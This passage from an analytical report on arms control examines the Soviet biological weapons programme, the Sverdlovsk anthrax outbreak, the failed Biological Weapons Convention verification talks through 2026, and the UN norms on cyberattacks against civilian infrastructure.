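The programme had enormous laboratories and factories but no delivery system that could reach the continental United States outside Alaska, which also suggests that its suppliers drove it. In his slides, Leitenberg describes a weapons-buying programme "run amok." Researchers still cannot establish who the intended targets were. Many of the programme's scientists guessed China, with which the Soviet Union had fought along the border in 1969, while Leitenberg thinks Europe must have been a target too.

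The fear of falling behind in genetics was real, and it made the scientists' case more persuasive. The Soviet military habitually copied American technology. An article about a new kind of weapon in an official Soviet military journal would normally have meant that the state approved of the idea, so Soviet officers tended to read speculative American articles as signs of official approval too. Ovchinnikov therefore only had to persuade generals that the Pentagon was bound to want a secret programme, not prove that it had one.

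The absence of inspection at least partly explains why Moscow also signed the treaty. Zilinskas lists the likelihood of keeping the programme secret among the six factors behind the decision. Signing also fitted the wider policy of the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that communists would have to "string along with the capitalists for a while" but would continue massive military programmes. The BWC demanded very little of a government prepared to lie, so Von Stein's idea that demanding treaties screen out unwilling states doesn't apply here.

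Stronger evidence comes from 1986, when the Politburo began to discuss the programme because negotiators in Geneva were working on a chemical weapons treaty that might bring inspectors to Soviet sites. According to Leitenberg's slides, the Politburo set a timetable for destroying the biological stockpiles and the lines for filling weapons. The Defence Ministry and Biopreparat won repeated extensions, and destruction apparently did not start until 1989. Advanced research never stopped. The prospect of inspections prompted the leadership to act, which 11 years of treaty membership had not done, but the aim was mainly to get rid of what inspectors would recognise.

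### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979 an anthrax epidemic killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million east of the Ural mountains. That October a Russian-language newspaper in West Germany reported a germ accident there. American analysts re-examined satellite pictures from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city.

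The Soviet government said that people had caught anthrax by eating meat from infected animals. This was plausible, because livestock in the region had carried the disease since before the revolution and sheep had died south of the city that spring. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States with a detailed account of 96 cases, all attributed to eating meat or touching infected animals. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had advised Kissinger to give up biological weapons, called the explanation "completely plausible." He had reason to be wary of American accusations. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts that Washington had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called yellow rain in Southeast Asia, and that Meselson and other researchers had found the claim unsupported.

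Meselson had been asking to take independent scientists to Sverdlovsk since the early 1980s, and he got permission after the Soviet Union collapsed. His team went in June 1992 and again in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the epidemic from gravestones, notes that pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies, and a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate the families. They also asked survivors and relatives of the dead where each victim had been in early April.

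In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) then traced the anthrax to its source. They mapped where 66 victims had probably been during the day, using home addresses for those who didn't go out to work. Sixty of these locations fell in a strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Contaminated meat would hardly have produced this pattern. Beyond the city, livestock had died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away.

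The team worked out the date of the release from five victims who lived and worked elsewhere in the city but had attended reservist classes at an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first victim anywhere fell ill on 4 April. Local airport records showed that between those dates the wind had blown along the strip only on the Monday. During the rest of the month it blew that way less than 2% of the time. Autopsies had already indicated that the victims had inhaled the anthrax. The team concluded that the anthrax had escaped into the air from the military laboratory on 2 April.

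That settled where the anthrax came from, but not whether the laboratory had broken the BWC, which permits defensive research. Meselson thought less than a gram had escaped, an amount that defensive work could explain. American weapons experts laughed at this estimate and believed pounds must have escaped. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who now goes by Ken Alibek, said Compound 19 had been producing anthrax on an industrial scale. The case for a violation therefore rests more on the accounts of Alibek and other insiders, and on Yeltsin's later admission, than on the map.

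The work continued after the accident. Boris Yeltsin, the regional party chief in 1979, later said that the head of the KGB had ordered the production facilities scrapped, but that the military had moved them to another region instead. Wampler and Blanton describe a new site in Kazakhstan that took over the lost production.

### Pasechnik's defection and Gorbachev's denials

*Meeting of Working Groups of the US National Academy of Sciences* records that American and Soviet scientists met at the Shemyakin Institute in Moscow on 6 October 1989 to discuss the control of biological weapons. A later director of the institute told an interviewer that it had helped carry out three secret decrees on what he called biosecurity, and credited Ovchinnikov with persuading the party to fund them. A few weeks after the meeting, Pasechnik, who by then directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected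 to Britain. He described the programme to British intelligence, which informed the United States.

*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) summarises Katayev's papers, which record a dispute in Moscow over what to tell the West. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested saying that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about having no biological weapons. The next day a deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew the passage as "unfortunate ambiguous wording."

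On 14 May the British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, wrote to Mikhail Gorbachev about the programme. His letter was selective and partly false, but after reading it Gorbachev must have known that the programme existed. Leitenberg believes Gorbachev already knew, while Hoffman considers his role before that date unclear. When Alibek brought over a draft reply to the protest, Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." On 1 August Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze met his American counterpart, James Baker, with a script that read, "We have no biological weapons."

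American and British leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev and Shevardnadze about the biological weapons programme on as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev accepted deep cuts in missiles, tanks and aircraft in the same period but would not close the programme. The military was misleading him about it, and he was losing control of the country and relying on hardliners for support. London and Washington kept the dispute private because they did not want to weaken him, but this also spared him the embarrassment that might have forced a change.

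In January 1991 Gorbachev let an American and British team visit four Biopreparat institutes. Months of negotiation over the terms had given the Soviets time to clean up. At one institute officials kept the visitors out of important rooms by claiming a quarantine, and at another senior managers contradicted a technician who had admitted to research on smallpox. The team came away more suspicious than before.

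### The 1992 agreement and why the visits stopped

Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, told President George Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were true. He banned the programme by decree in April, and in May he described the admission publicly: "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush." Leitenberg believes the Americans forced him to admit it. Yeltsin also had a grievance against the KGB and the military, which he thought had lied to him about Sverdlovsk.

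More defectors reported that work was continuing, and in September Britain, Russia and the United States reached the Trilateral Agreement. Russia agreed to let the other two visit any non-military biological site at any time, provided they protected commercial secrets. Visits to military sites were to follow. Russia could inspect American and British sites in return.

Inspectors visited four places in Russia in October 1993 and January 1994. At three of them, Kelly reports, they found signs of weapons work since 1975, including large production halls built to withstand attack and space for filling weapons. They found no weapons, and Russia could try to explain away everything they did find. Still, everything they saw supported what Pasechnik had told the British, which gave them more confidence in his descriptions of the places they could not enter.

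The visits stopped because the sides never agreed on terms for military sites. Russian negotiators wanted detailed rules first, including a two-day limit and a narrow definition of what counted as a site. They also asked to see American military medical laboratories in other countries. The Americans and the British gave a confidential account of their past weapons programmes in April 1994. Russia's account that October fell far short of what they had expected. In Leitenberg's view, the Russian military and the VPK set out to end the process.

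Reciprocity helped them. Gorbachev's original invitation had asked for nothing in return, but by late 1990 Moscow was demanding equal access, as though both sides were under suspicion. In February 1994 Russian inspectors visited two American sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its trade secrets that it agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened personally. This was the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, except that the secrets at risk belonged to a company that nobody seriously suspected. The worry spread to other American drug companies and mattered again when governments tried to write inspection rules for every BWC member.

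Western governments also had other business with Russia, much of it more likely to succeed. The last step came in April 1996, when the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state and received no reply.

### What the treaty changed

The Soviet Union built biological weapons despite the BWC, but the treaty made them more awkward to own. Zilinskas reports that the programme was classified even more highly than the nuclear one, because it was about to become illegal. The state had to maintain a civilian front, give thousands of employees false stories and file untrue declarations with the UN. It also could not use the weapons to deter anyone. By contrast, no treaty then banned states from possessing chemical weapons, and Moscow led American officials to think that it was stronger in them than it was.

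The treaty also helped the Soviets hide the programme. It allows biodefence, so institutes could claim to be doing that if anyone saw through their civilian cover story. When the Carter and Reagan administrations protested about Sverdlovsk, Soviet diplomats accused them of harming the BWC.

The BWC gave foreign governments a legal ground for complaint, though this achieved nothing for a decade. In 1989 the defector Pasechnik provided new evidence. The treaty then mattered a good deal, because he had revealed a violation and not just a rival's secret weapon. Britain and the United States could demand that Moscow end the violation instead of asking for a favour, and Yeltsin could admit that his country had broken a public promise.

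By the four tests, the Soviet Union showed no restraint when it signed the treaty. It gave up nothing it valued, and the programme grew faster than before. The destruction of the stockpiles from 1989 is better evidence of restraint, since the Defence Ministry resisted it for years and the leadership eventually insisted on it. But the standby factories could have replaced the weapons within a year, and research continued. At each stage the activity moved somewhere harder to see, from Sverdlovsk to Kazakhstan after the accident, and from finished weapons to laboratories when inspectors seemed likely to come.

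The two halves of the programme diverged after 1992. Western aid opened most of the Biopreparat and agricultural sites to foreigners, who found ordinary research and commercial work there. Kelly thinks Russia's economic collapse did more than arms control to bring about the conversion of sites such as Obolensk. In the military half, the officers who had run the programme kept their posts despite Yeltsin's promise to dismiss them, and under Vladimir Putin the government again claimed that the Soviet Union had never had offensive weapons. The three main military institutes have stayed closed to foreign inspectors, and the United States still questions whether Russia complies with the treaty.

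## The dispute over inspecting biological facilities, 1991–2026

While London, Washington and Moscow were arguing over visits to one another's sites, the other members of the BWC were considering inspections for everyone. In 1991 the members asked a group of government experts whether the treaty could be verified. By 1993 the experts had identified 21 possible measures and thought some would help. Nobody has studied the technical side of verification as thoroughly since, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), one of the analyst Richard Guthrie's bulletins on the treaty's Geneva meetings.

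Members already exchanged information through annual declarations, which they set up in 1987 and extended in 1991 to cover biodefence programmes and past weapons programmes. Submitting a declaration is a political promise rather than a legal duty, and nobody checks the declarations. Even in 2025, a record year, only 117 of the 189 members had submitted one by early December.

### The protocol of 1995–2001

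In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, put forward a complete draft of about 200 pages in March 2001.

Under this draft, each member would declare the sites most useful to a weapons programme, such as biodefence laboratories, vaccine factories and laboratories handling the most dangerous germs. Inspectors from a new international organisation would make short visits, announced in advance, to declared sites picked at random. They would check whether the declaration was accurate, and the host would decide how much they saw.

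A member that suspected another of cheating could also request a challenge investigation. Inspectors might go to a facility, declared or not, or to a place where someone appeared to have released a biological agent. The organisation's governing council would have to approve an investigation of a facility. The host could cover equipment or close off rooms, but would have to try to answer the suspicion another way.

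The drafters meant these provisions to work together. A government that hid weapons work in a vaccine factory could declare the factory and risk a visit, or omit it and risk a foreign intelligence service noticing and asking for an investigation.

On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He argued that it would catch few cheats, because so many ordinary laboratories and factories have equipment that could make biological agents. As a hypothetical example, if inspectors visited 100 out of 5,000 such sites a year, a cheat would have a 2% chance of a visit in any one year, and would have time to hide evidence first. A cheat could even cite an uneventful visit as evidence of innocence.

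Mahley also said the protocol would "put national security and confidential business information at risk." The United States had an unusually large biodefence programme and drug industry, so it would have more to declare than most members and more to lose from visits. Inspectors in a biodefence laboratory might learn which diseases American troops were poorly protected against. Drug companies feared that visits would expose their production methods, as Pfizer had when the Russians visited.

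European governments and many arms control specialists defended the draft. They replied that random visits were meant to keep declarations accurate, and that challenge investigations, based on intelligence, would deal with suspected weapons. Chemical companies had accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. The defenders also complained that American negotiators had themselves weakened the draft by seeking looser rules for declaring biodefence sites and a higher threshold for starting investigations.

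Mahley was probably right that random visits would rarely find a weapons programme. But if the host controls what inspectors see, a visit is also unlikely to expose many secrets, which weakens his other objection. His case against challenge investigations was weaker. After the Sverdlovsk outbreak, independent scientists waited 13 years to reach the city. A protocol would have given other governments a right to ask for access within days, and a refusal would have been informative.

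The talks required consensus, so the American refusal ended them, although several delegations wanted to continue. That December the United States proposed abolishing the negotiating group, and the treaty's five-yearly review conference adjourned for a year. The Obama administration announced in 2009 that it would not revive the negotiations.

Other governments never had to say whether they would accept the protocol. Russia wanted lists of agents and threshold quantities, which critics feared would undermine a ban deliberately written without such lists. China was reluctant to accept routine visits, and some developing countries wanted Western export controls lifted in return for agreeing.

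### Three secret American projects

On 4 September 2001, six weeks after Mahley's announcement, The New York Times revealed three secret biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon had assembled a small production plant from commercially available equipment, to learn whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed, and had run it with harmless microbes. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reported, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

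The United States had not mentioned the projects in its annual declarations. Officials told the newspaper that the need to keep such work secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. The worry about biodefence that Mahley had raised in July was therefore at least partly about keeping such projects secret.

The government said all three projects were lawful because their purpose was defensive. That argument is strongest for the plant and the anthrax, since Article I allows agents for protective purposes. The bomblet is harder to defend, because the clause on weapons designed for hostile purposes contains no exception for defence. Supporters of the test could answer that a model built for study has no hostile purpose. Critics thought a bomb was a weapon whatever its builders meant to learn from it. Officials in the Clinton administration had been divided on the question.

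Kissinger's committee had not settled the same question in 1969. If American intelligence had found the same three projects in Russia, Washington would probably have treated them as signs of a weapons programme.

### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

Later that September, someone began posting letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, who died in 2008 before he could be tried.

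Spending on civilian biodefence rose from a few hundred million dollars a year to several billion. In 2004 Congress approved $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and treatments. Congress's auditors reported in 2007 that the number of American laboratories with the highest level of containment had grown from five before the attacks to 15, including planned ones. They also found that no federal agency knew how many laboratories operated at the next level down.

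Most of this work was plainly medical, but some involved studying what an attacker might do. Leitenberg, the historian of the Soviet programme, was among those who warned that parts of it could breach the treaty, or appear to foreigners to do so.

The United States also paid for laboratories abroad, starting in the former Soviet Union after the Cold War, to secure collections of dangerous germs and give weapons scientists other work. Russian officials described these laboratories as a ring of American military sites around their country, and in 2018 they alleged that one in Georgia was doing secret weapons research. Starting in 2020, China demanded access to Fort Detrick, while other governments were asking whether Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan.

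Both governments had an obvious interest in changing the subject. But a country that had hidden three projects and refused inspections was in a weak position to ask others to accept its biodefence work without verification.

### What Russia and China want checked

In its official statements, China supports inspection more strongly than the other two powers. In a November 2025 policy paper quoted by CBW Events, it called for "a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism." Chinese diplomats regularly point out that the United States blocked such a protocol in 2001.

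China's response to requests for outside access has been less encouraging. In July 2021 it rejected a World Health Organization plan for further research into the origins of Covid-19 that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. The WHO did not make that request under the BWC. A government may resent an inquiry aimed at it alone and still accept rules that apply to everyone, but a challenge investigation would also single out one country.

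Russia also says it wants binding verification. In the meantime, it has proposed expanding the annual declarations to cover military medical work abroad, a change that would mainly affect the United States. It has shown much less interest in disclosing more about its own military institutes.

### American accusations and the replies

In its April 2025 arms control compliance report, the US State Department (2025) stated without qualification that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and is violating the BWC. It has made this accusation in roughly the same form since 2021. In the 2025 report, the department also stated that Russia could produce and use biological agents for a range of military purposes.

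The public evidence does not prove the accusation. The State Department cites an expensive renovation of a former Soviet virus weapons institute at Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, and Russian declarations that repeatedly report "nothing new." It also says that Russia has never declared its Defence Ministry sites and has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. All this is consistent with either a weapons programme or a very secretive biodefence programme. The classified evidence may be much stronger, but American accusations about biological weapons have a mixed record. Washington was right about the Soviet Union and wrong about Iraq in 2003.

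The State Department is less certain about China. It "raises concern" about research on toxins at Chinese military medical institutions, including toxins from marine animals, which China does not mention in its declarations. It does not accuse China of having a weapons programme now, but it concludes that China had one from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, with production at two sites. It says it lacks the information to determine whether China ever eliminated that programme. China joined the BWC in 1984, so if the dates are right, the programme continued for several years while China was a party to the treaty.

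Russia and China reject these findings. Russia denies having biological weapons and accuses the United States of making them. China says it has never had a biological weapons programme and has always met its obligations. It has filed a declaration every year since 1989, but none mentions the two alleged production sites.

### Russia's complaint about Ukraine

In March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia alleged that the United States was running a biological weapons programme there. The United States had spent about $200 million since 2005 on 46 Ukrainian laboratories and health facilities, and said the money was for detecting disease and storing germs safely. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no such weapons programme.

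Russia first called a meeting of the treaty's members under Article V to discuss its complaint. The meeting ended in September 2022 without agreement. In October Russia became the first country to complain to the Security Council under Article VI, and proposed that the Council set up a commission to investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

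The proposal fell seven votes short of the nine required, so none of the three opponents needed to use its veto. Most of the Council apparently found the evidence unpersuasive. Even so, the first use of Article VI confirmed an old criticism of the treaty, since the accused country could vote on whether to investigate itself. According to an article reposted on Longterm Wiki, the Russian charges helped bring governments back to discussing verification.

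In June 2026 the accusation gained support from the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard. She released material on what her office called "longstanding" American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine, as RFE/RL reports in *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*. Funding a laboratory that handles dangerous germs is not evidence of a weapons programme, and the US government had publicly acknowledged its support for the Ukrainian laboratories years before. Raymond (2026), in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, calls her claims misinformation.

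### The working group and Trump's offer, 2022–2026

In December 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group to strengthen it, with 60 days of meetings over four years. Verification was one of its seven topics. Members also wanted a body to advise on scientific developments and another to help poorer countries use biology for peaceful purposes, but neither would carry out inspections. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block agreement.

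By late 2024, many countries strongly supported holding a special conference the following year to create the two bodies. On the second-to-last evening of the December session, Russia objected that the group's mandate did not allow this. The United States and 38 other countries signed a paper disagreeing, but the plan failed, and the session ended without even a procedural report. Russia also reduced the treaty's annual meetings in 2023, 2024 and 2025 to formalities by objecting to how outside observers would take part.

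CBW Events describes Russia as using procedural objections to prevent substantive discussion, whereas Iran, the other frequent objector, has long-standing policy disagreements. It is harder to offer Russia a compromise because its aims are less clear.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust." Few specialists had expected the offer. Russia called the idea "brilliant" (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*).

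Trump did not explain how the system would work. Software might search scientific papers, trade records and other open sources for signs of a hidden programme and help inspectors decide where to look. It could not replace inspectors, because the most important information is inside buildings that the suspected government controls. Even with good data, it would still be hard to judge whether dangerous work had a peaceful purpose. CBW Events warns that governments might not trust a shared system if they could not see how it reached its conclusions.

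Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought the technical objections were sound but the political opening mattered more. By early December he knew of no further US action. On 15 December the United States held an event on the proposal in Geneva. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno attended, but the event left many questions open.

In the negotiations, American delegates were more cautious than their president. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that in February 2026 they proposed confining verification to Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Some delegations wanted to include the promise to share technology, and others pointed out that articles beyond those two also contain prohibitions. The American proposal was reasonable enough, since nearly every serious accusation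 concerns Articles I and II. But in August the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures, which is harder to reconcile with an offer to enforce the treaty.

| Session | Progress | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Plan for a special conference failed | Russia, over the group's mandate |
| December 2025 | About half the draft report agreed | Russia and Iran, on many paragraphs; the United States, over guidelines named after the Chinese city of Tianjin |
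| February 2026 | About 75% agreed, at least informally | The United States, over the scope of verification; wider splits over consensus and binding measures |
| August 2026 | 93.5% agreed, at least informally | Russia and Iran; the United States, over binding measures and outside donors |

In 2022 the United States advocated endorsing the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists, but by August 2026 it wanted to delete the sentence that mentioned them. China had already accepted "acknowledge" in place of "endorse" and would make no further concessions. The guidelines do not concern inspection, so the change in the US position suggests how far rivalry with China had spread into routine drafting.

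The percentages make agreement look closer than it was. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that no government has to stand by an agreed paragraph if the whole report fails. The chairman had also set aside some of the hardest questions, including when a decision would need consensus. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes good progress on the scientific body but deep disagreement over countries' right to restrict exports. A week before the August session, Russian and Iranian ministers had agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC.

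Delegates settled most of the draft wording on verification in August. It would only have the 2027 review conference set up another working group to discuss possible ways of checking compliance. Any inspections would require further negotiation after that.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding." The final session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

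### Supporting the ban and accepting inspection

All three powers support the ban on biological weapons, but their support is little evidence of restraint. The United States had given up its weapons before the treaty existed, and Russia and China say they have none. Accepting inspectors would require each of them to sacrifice something, so the four tests are more useful when applied to their positions on inspection.

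The United States has not given up anything it valued for inspection. In 2001 it rejected the protocol to protect its biodefence laboratories and drug companies, and it maintained that refusal after the administration left office. Trump's offer departed from this pattern, but so far it has consisted only of a speech and an event. Biodefence is the obvious legal substitute for weapons work, and it grew enormously after 2001. Most of that growth was a response to the anthrax letters. The protocol would not have prevented the growth, but it would have let foreigners see more of the work.

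Under pressure, Russia opened some biological facilities to foreign visitors in the early 1990s, but it stopped when the pressure eased. It never opened its military institutes, where forbidden work continues, according to the State Department. Since 2022, Russia has called for an investigation of American-funded laboratories in Ukraine while obstructing the meetings that might lead to inspections of its own facilities.

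China is the hardest to judge. It has been able to support a binding protocol without having to sign one, because the United States has opposed it. China's record on weapons may be better than the United States suspects. If China did have a programme until the late 1980s and then closed it, it gave up working weapons after joining the treaty, which would be stronger evidence of restraint than anything in the American record. But outsiders cannot establish whether that happened while China denies that the programme ever existed.

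## United Nations cyber norms and attacks on civilian infrastructure, 1998–2026

A cyber operation gives a government access to someone else's computers, which it can use to spy, disrupt services or destroy equipment. No treaty bans the tools for this, and inspectors would have little chance of enforcing a ban, because the tools are software, which a state can copy, hide or delete in seconds. Governments have instead tried to agree on how states should behave, as Vaynman and Volpe suggest for technologies that inspectors can't monitor effectively. Governments have discussed the subject at the United Nations since 1998. The best-known result is a 2015 norm against damaging critical infrastructure, which means services that a population depends on, such as power grids, water systems and hospitals.

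### What the three powers wanted

Russia started the talks in 1998. That September its foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, warned the UN Secretary-General that information weapons might have effects comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction, and in December the General Assembly adopted a Russian resolution on the subject. Russia wanted a treaty, which would have suited it because it lagged well behind the United States in computing.

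Russian diplomats used "information security" to mean controlling information as well as protecting computers. In 2011 Russia, China and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct under which governments would help curb information that incites extremism or secession, or that undermines another country's stability. Western governments saw this as a licence for censorship. China shared Russia's interest in a treaty and in state control of information, but usually let Russia lead.

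The United States argued that existing international law already covered cyber operations and that nobody could verify a new treaty. In 2005 it cast the only vote against Russia's annual resolution. Under President Obama it became more willing to negotiate, but only over voluntary norms. In comments to a later working group, the U.S. government described these norms as non-binding and as applying in peacetime. They would leave it free to spy, at which it was probably the best in the world. (It objected to the theft of business secrets, but took that up with China separately.)

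Each side was therefore asking for rules that would constrain its rivals more than itself.

### Stuxnet and the first expert reports

The UN gave the problem to small groups of government-appointed experts, who could issue a report only by consensus. The first group failed to agree on a report in 2005. The second produced a short one in July 2010, noting that states were reportedly developing information technology for use in war and intelligence.

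A month earlier, a Belarusian security company had discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had been sabotaging Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. In 2012 The New York Times reported that the United States and Israel had built it under a programme that began under President George W. Bush and accelerated under Obama. Neither government has officially acknowledged this.

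The United States was also openly preparing for this kind of conflict. In June 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, ordered the creation of US Cyber Command, a military headquarters responsible for defending American military networks and attacking foreign ones, and it began work in May 2010. The United States was negotiating its first agreed UN report on cyber security while setting up a cyber force and, if the press accounts are right, destroying another country's machinery.

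Stuxnet showed other governments that software could destroy industrial equipment, though its supporters could say that it delayed a nuclear programme without killing anyone and did not target an essential civilian service such as a hospital. In August 2012 an attack that American officials blamed on Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company.

A third UN expert group agreed in 2013 that international law applies in cyberspace, as the United States wanted, and that state sovereignty also applies there, which mattered more to Russia and China.

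### The 2015 norm and its gaps

In June 2015 experts from 20 states, including all three powers, agreed on 11 norms, which the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) describes as voluntary and non-binding. One is that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online, and another protects the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents. The norm on infrastructure is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support an operation "contrary to its obligations under international law" that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public.

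The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* notes that the United States had pushed for this norm. When Secretary of State John Kerry proposed a version of it in Seoul that May, he did not mention international law. The summary at the front of the United Nations report also omits the reference to international law. That reference matters because it limits the norm to operations that some legal rule already forbids. The experts likewise wrote that all 11 norms do not seek to restrict anything that international law allows.

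Governments disagree about what international law allows in cyberspace. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that no specific rule of sovereignty forbids a cyber operation merely because it interferes with computers in another country. Other states, including France, think such a rule exists. Most states have not said what they think, and by October 2026 only 37 had published a position on how international law applies in cyberspace, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026).

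The norm also offers little guidance once a war has begun. The laws of war allow attacks on military objectives, which can include a power station that supplies an army base, but they require the attacker to limit harm to civilians.

The word "damages" leaves the largest gap. A state that hides inside a rival's electricity network has damaged nothing and impaired no service, so it can claim to be complying, even if it means to cut off the power in a future war. Security specialists call this pre-positioning. Critics reply that preparing to break a norm is hard to reconcile with supporting it. But a ban on access would also ban much spying, which none of the three powers was willing to give up, and spying and pre-positioning look much the same to the victim at first.

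States also never agreed on a list of protected sectors, and each decides for itself which infrastructure counts as critical. The official American list has 16 sectors and covers casinos and sports stadiums as well as dams and hospitals.

The experts observed that a number of states were developing military capabilities and that the use of information technology in future conflicts was becoming more likely, but they did not ask anyone to stop building weapons.

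### Ukraine's blackout, the 2017 breakdown and NotPetya

On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on UN members to let the experts' report guide them. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies. Engineers restored it within about six hours by operating equipment manually. This was the first blackout anyone had publicly traced to a cyberattack. A second attack almost a year later cut off part of Kyiv's supply for about an hour.

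Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied involvement. US prosecutors did not charge anyone until October 2020, when they indicted six Russian military intelligence officers over the two attacks and other operations. The 2015 blackout is close to a textbook violation of the norm. Russia could hardly argue that the laws of war applied instead, because it also denied taking part in the fighting in eastern Ukraine.

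A new UN expert group, now with 25 members, tried to go further and collapsed on 23 June 2017. Its draft would have acknowledged a state's right to defend itself against a cyber operation serious enough to count as an armed attack. It would also have recognised countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. The draft would also have said that humanitarian law, the part of the laws of war that protects civilians, applies to cyber operations.

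Cuba rejected these additions, and Russia and China reportedly did too. According to Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017), Cuba objected that the draft would equate malicious hacking with armed attack, invite states to act unilaterally, and legitimise war in cyberspace. The chief American delegate, Markoff, concluded in *Explanation of Position* (2017) that the objectors believed they could act online "with no limits or constraints on their actions."

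Just Security considers the objections legally weak, since rules on how to fight don't make it lawful to start a war. It suggests that some objectors may have wanted to deny Western states a legal basis for retaliating, which is plausible for Russia. Cuba had a better reason to object, because a country that cannot reliably identify its attacker gains little from a right to retaliate, while stronger countries gain a great deal. The United States was mainly seeking recognition of its right to respond. It was not offering to give up any of its own operations, although humanitarian law would have restricted them in wartime.

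Four days after the talks collapsed, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian businesses to the rest of the world. It made computers permanently unusable at Ukrainian banks, ministries and hospitals, and staff at Chernobyl had to monitor radiation by hand. It also stopped work at container terminals belonging to the Danish shipping company Maersk and disrupted vaccine production at the American drug company Merck. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

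In February 2018 the United States, Britain and several allies blamed the Russian military for the NotPetya cyberattack. The White House called the attack reckless and indiscriminate and promised consequences, but did not mention the UN norm.

### The United States moves into rivals' networks

In 2018 the United States changed how it used its cyber forces. Cyber Command announced a policy of "persistent engagement," under which it would contest rivals continuously instead of waiting for an attack. In September the Pentagon said it would "defend forward" by disrupting hostile activity at its source, even when that activity fell short of armed conflict. In practice this meant operations inside foreign networks, which President Trump had made easier to approve in August.

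The Pentagon's strategy also endorsed the work of the UN expert groups, including the norm against damaging civilian infrastructure in peacetime. American forces could respect that norm and still enter a Russian network to disable a group of hackers. On the day of the November 2018 congressional elections, for example, Cyber Command reportedly blocked internet access for a Russian company that spread political propaganda.

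Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two of the theorists behind persistent engagement, thought this kind of contact would lead rivals to limit their own operations. Each side would learn from experience what the other tolerated, much as it might by bargaining, and would mostly stay within those limits. Critics worried that a government that found foreign soldiers in its networks would not know when they meant to stop. The theory is difficult to test because both sides hide most of what they do.

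In June 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had placed potentially damaging code inside Russia's electricity grid. Officials described it partly as a warning and partly as preparation for a conflict. In 2018 American agencies had said that Russian government hackers were inside the US energy sector. Trump denied the report and called it "a virtual act of treason," but national security officials had told the newspaper that they did not object to publication. They may have wanted Russia to read it, since the code could deter Russia only if Russia knew about it.

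### From two rival forums to a permanent one

After the failure of 2017, the UN set up a working group open to every member, sponsored by Russia, and another small expert group, sponsored by the United States. Both groups agreed on reports in 2021 that reaffirmed the 11 norms. A second open working group followed and ran until July 2025. In May 2024 it launched a directory of officials whom governments can contact during a cyber incident, an idea that came from Russia.

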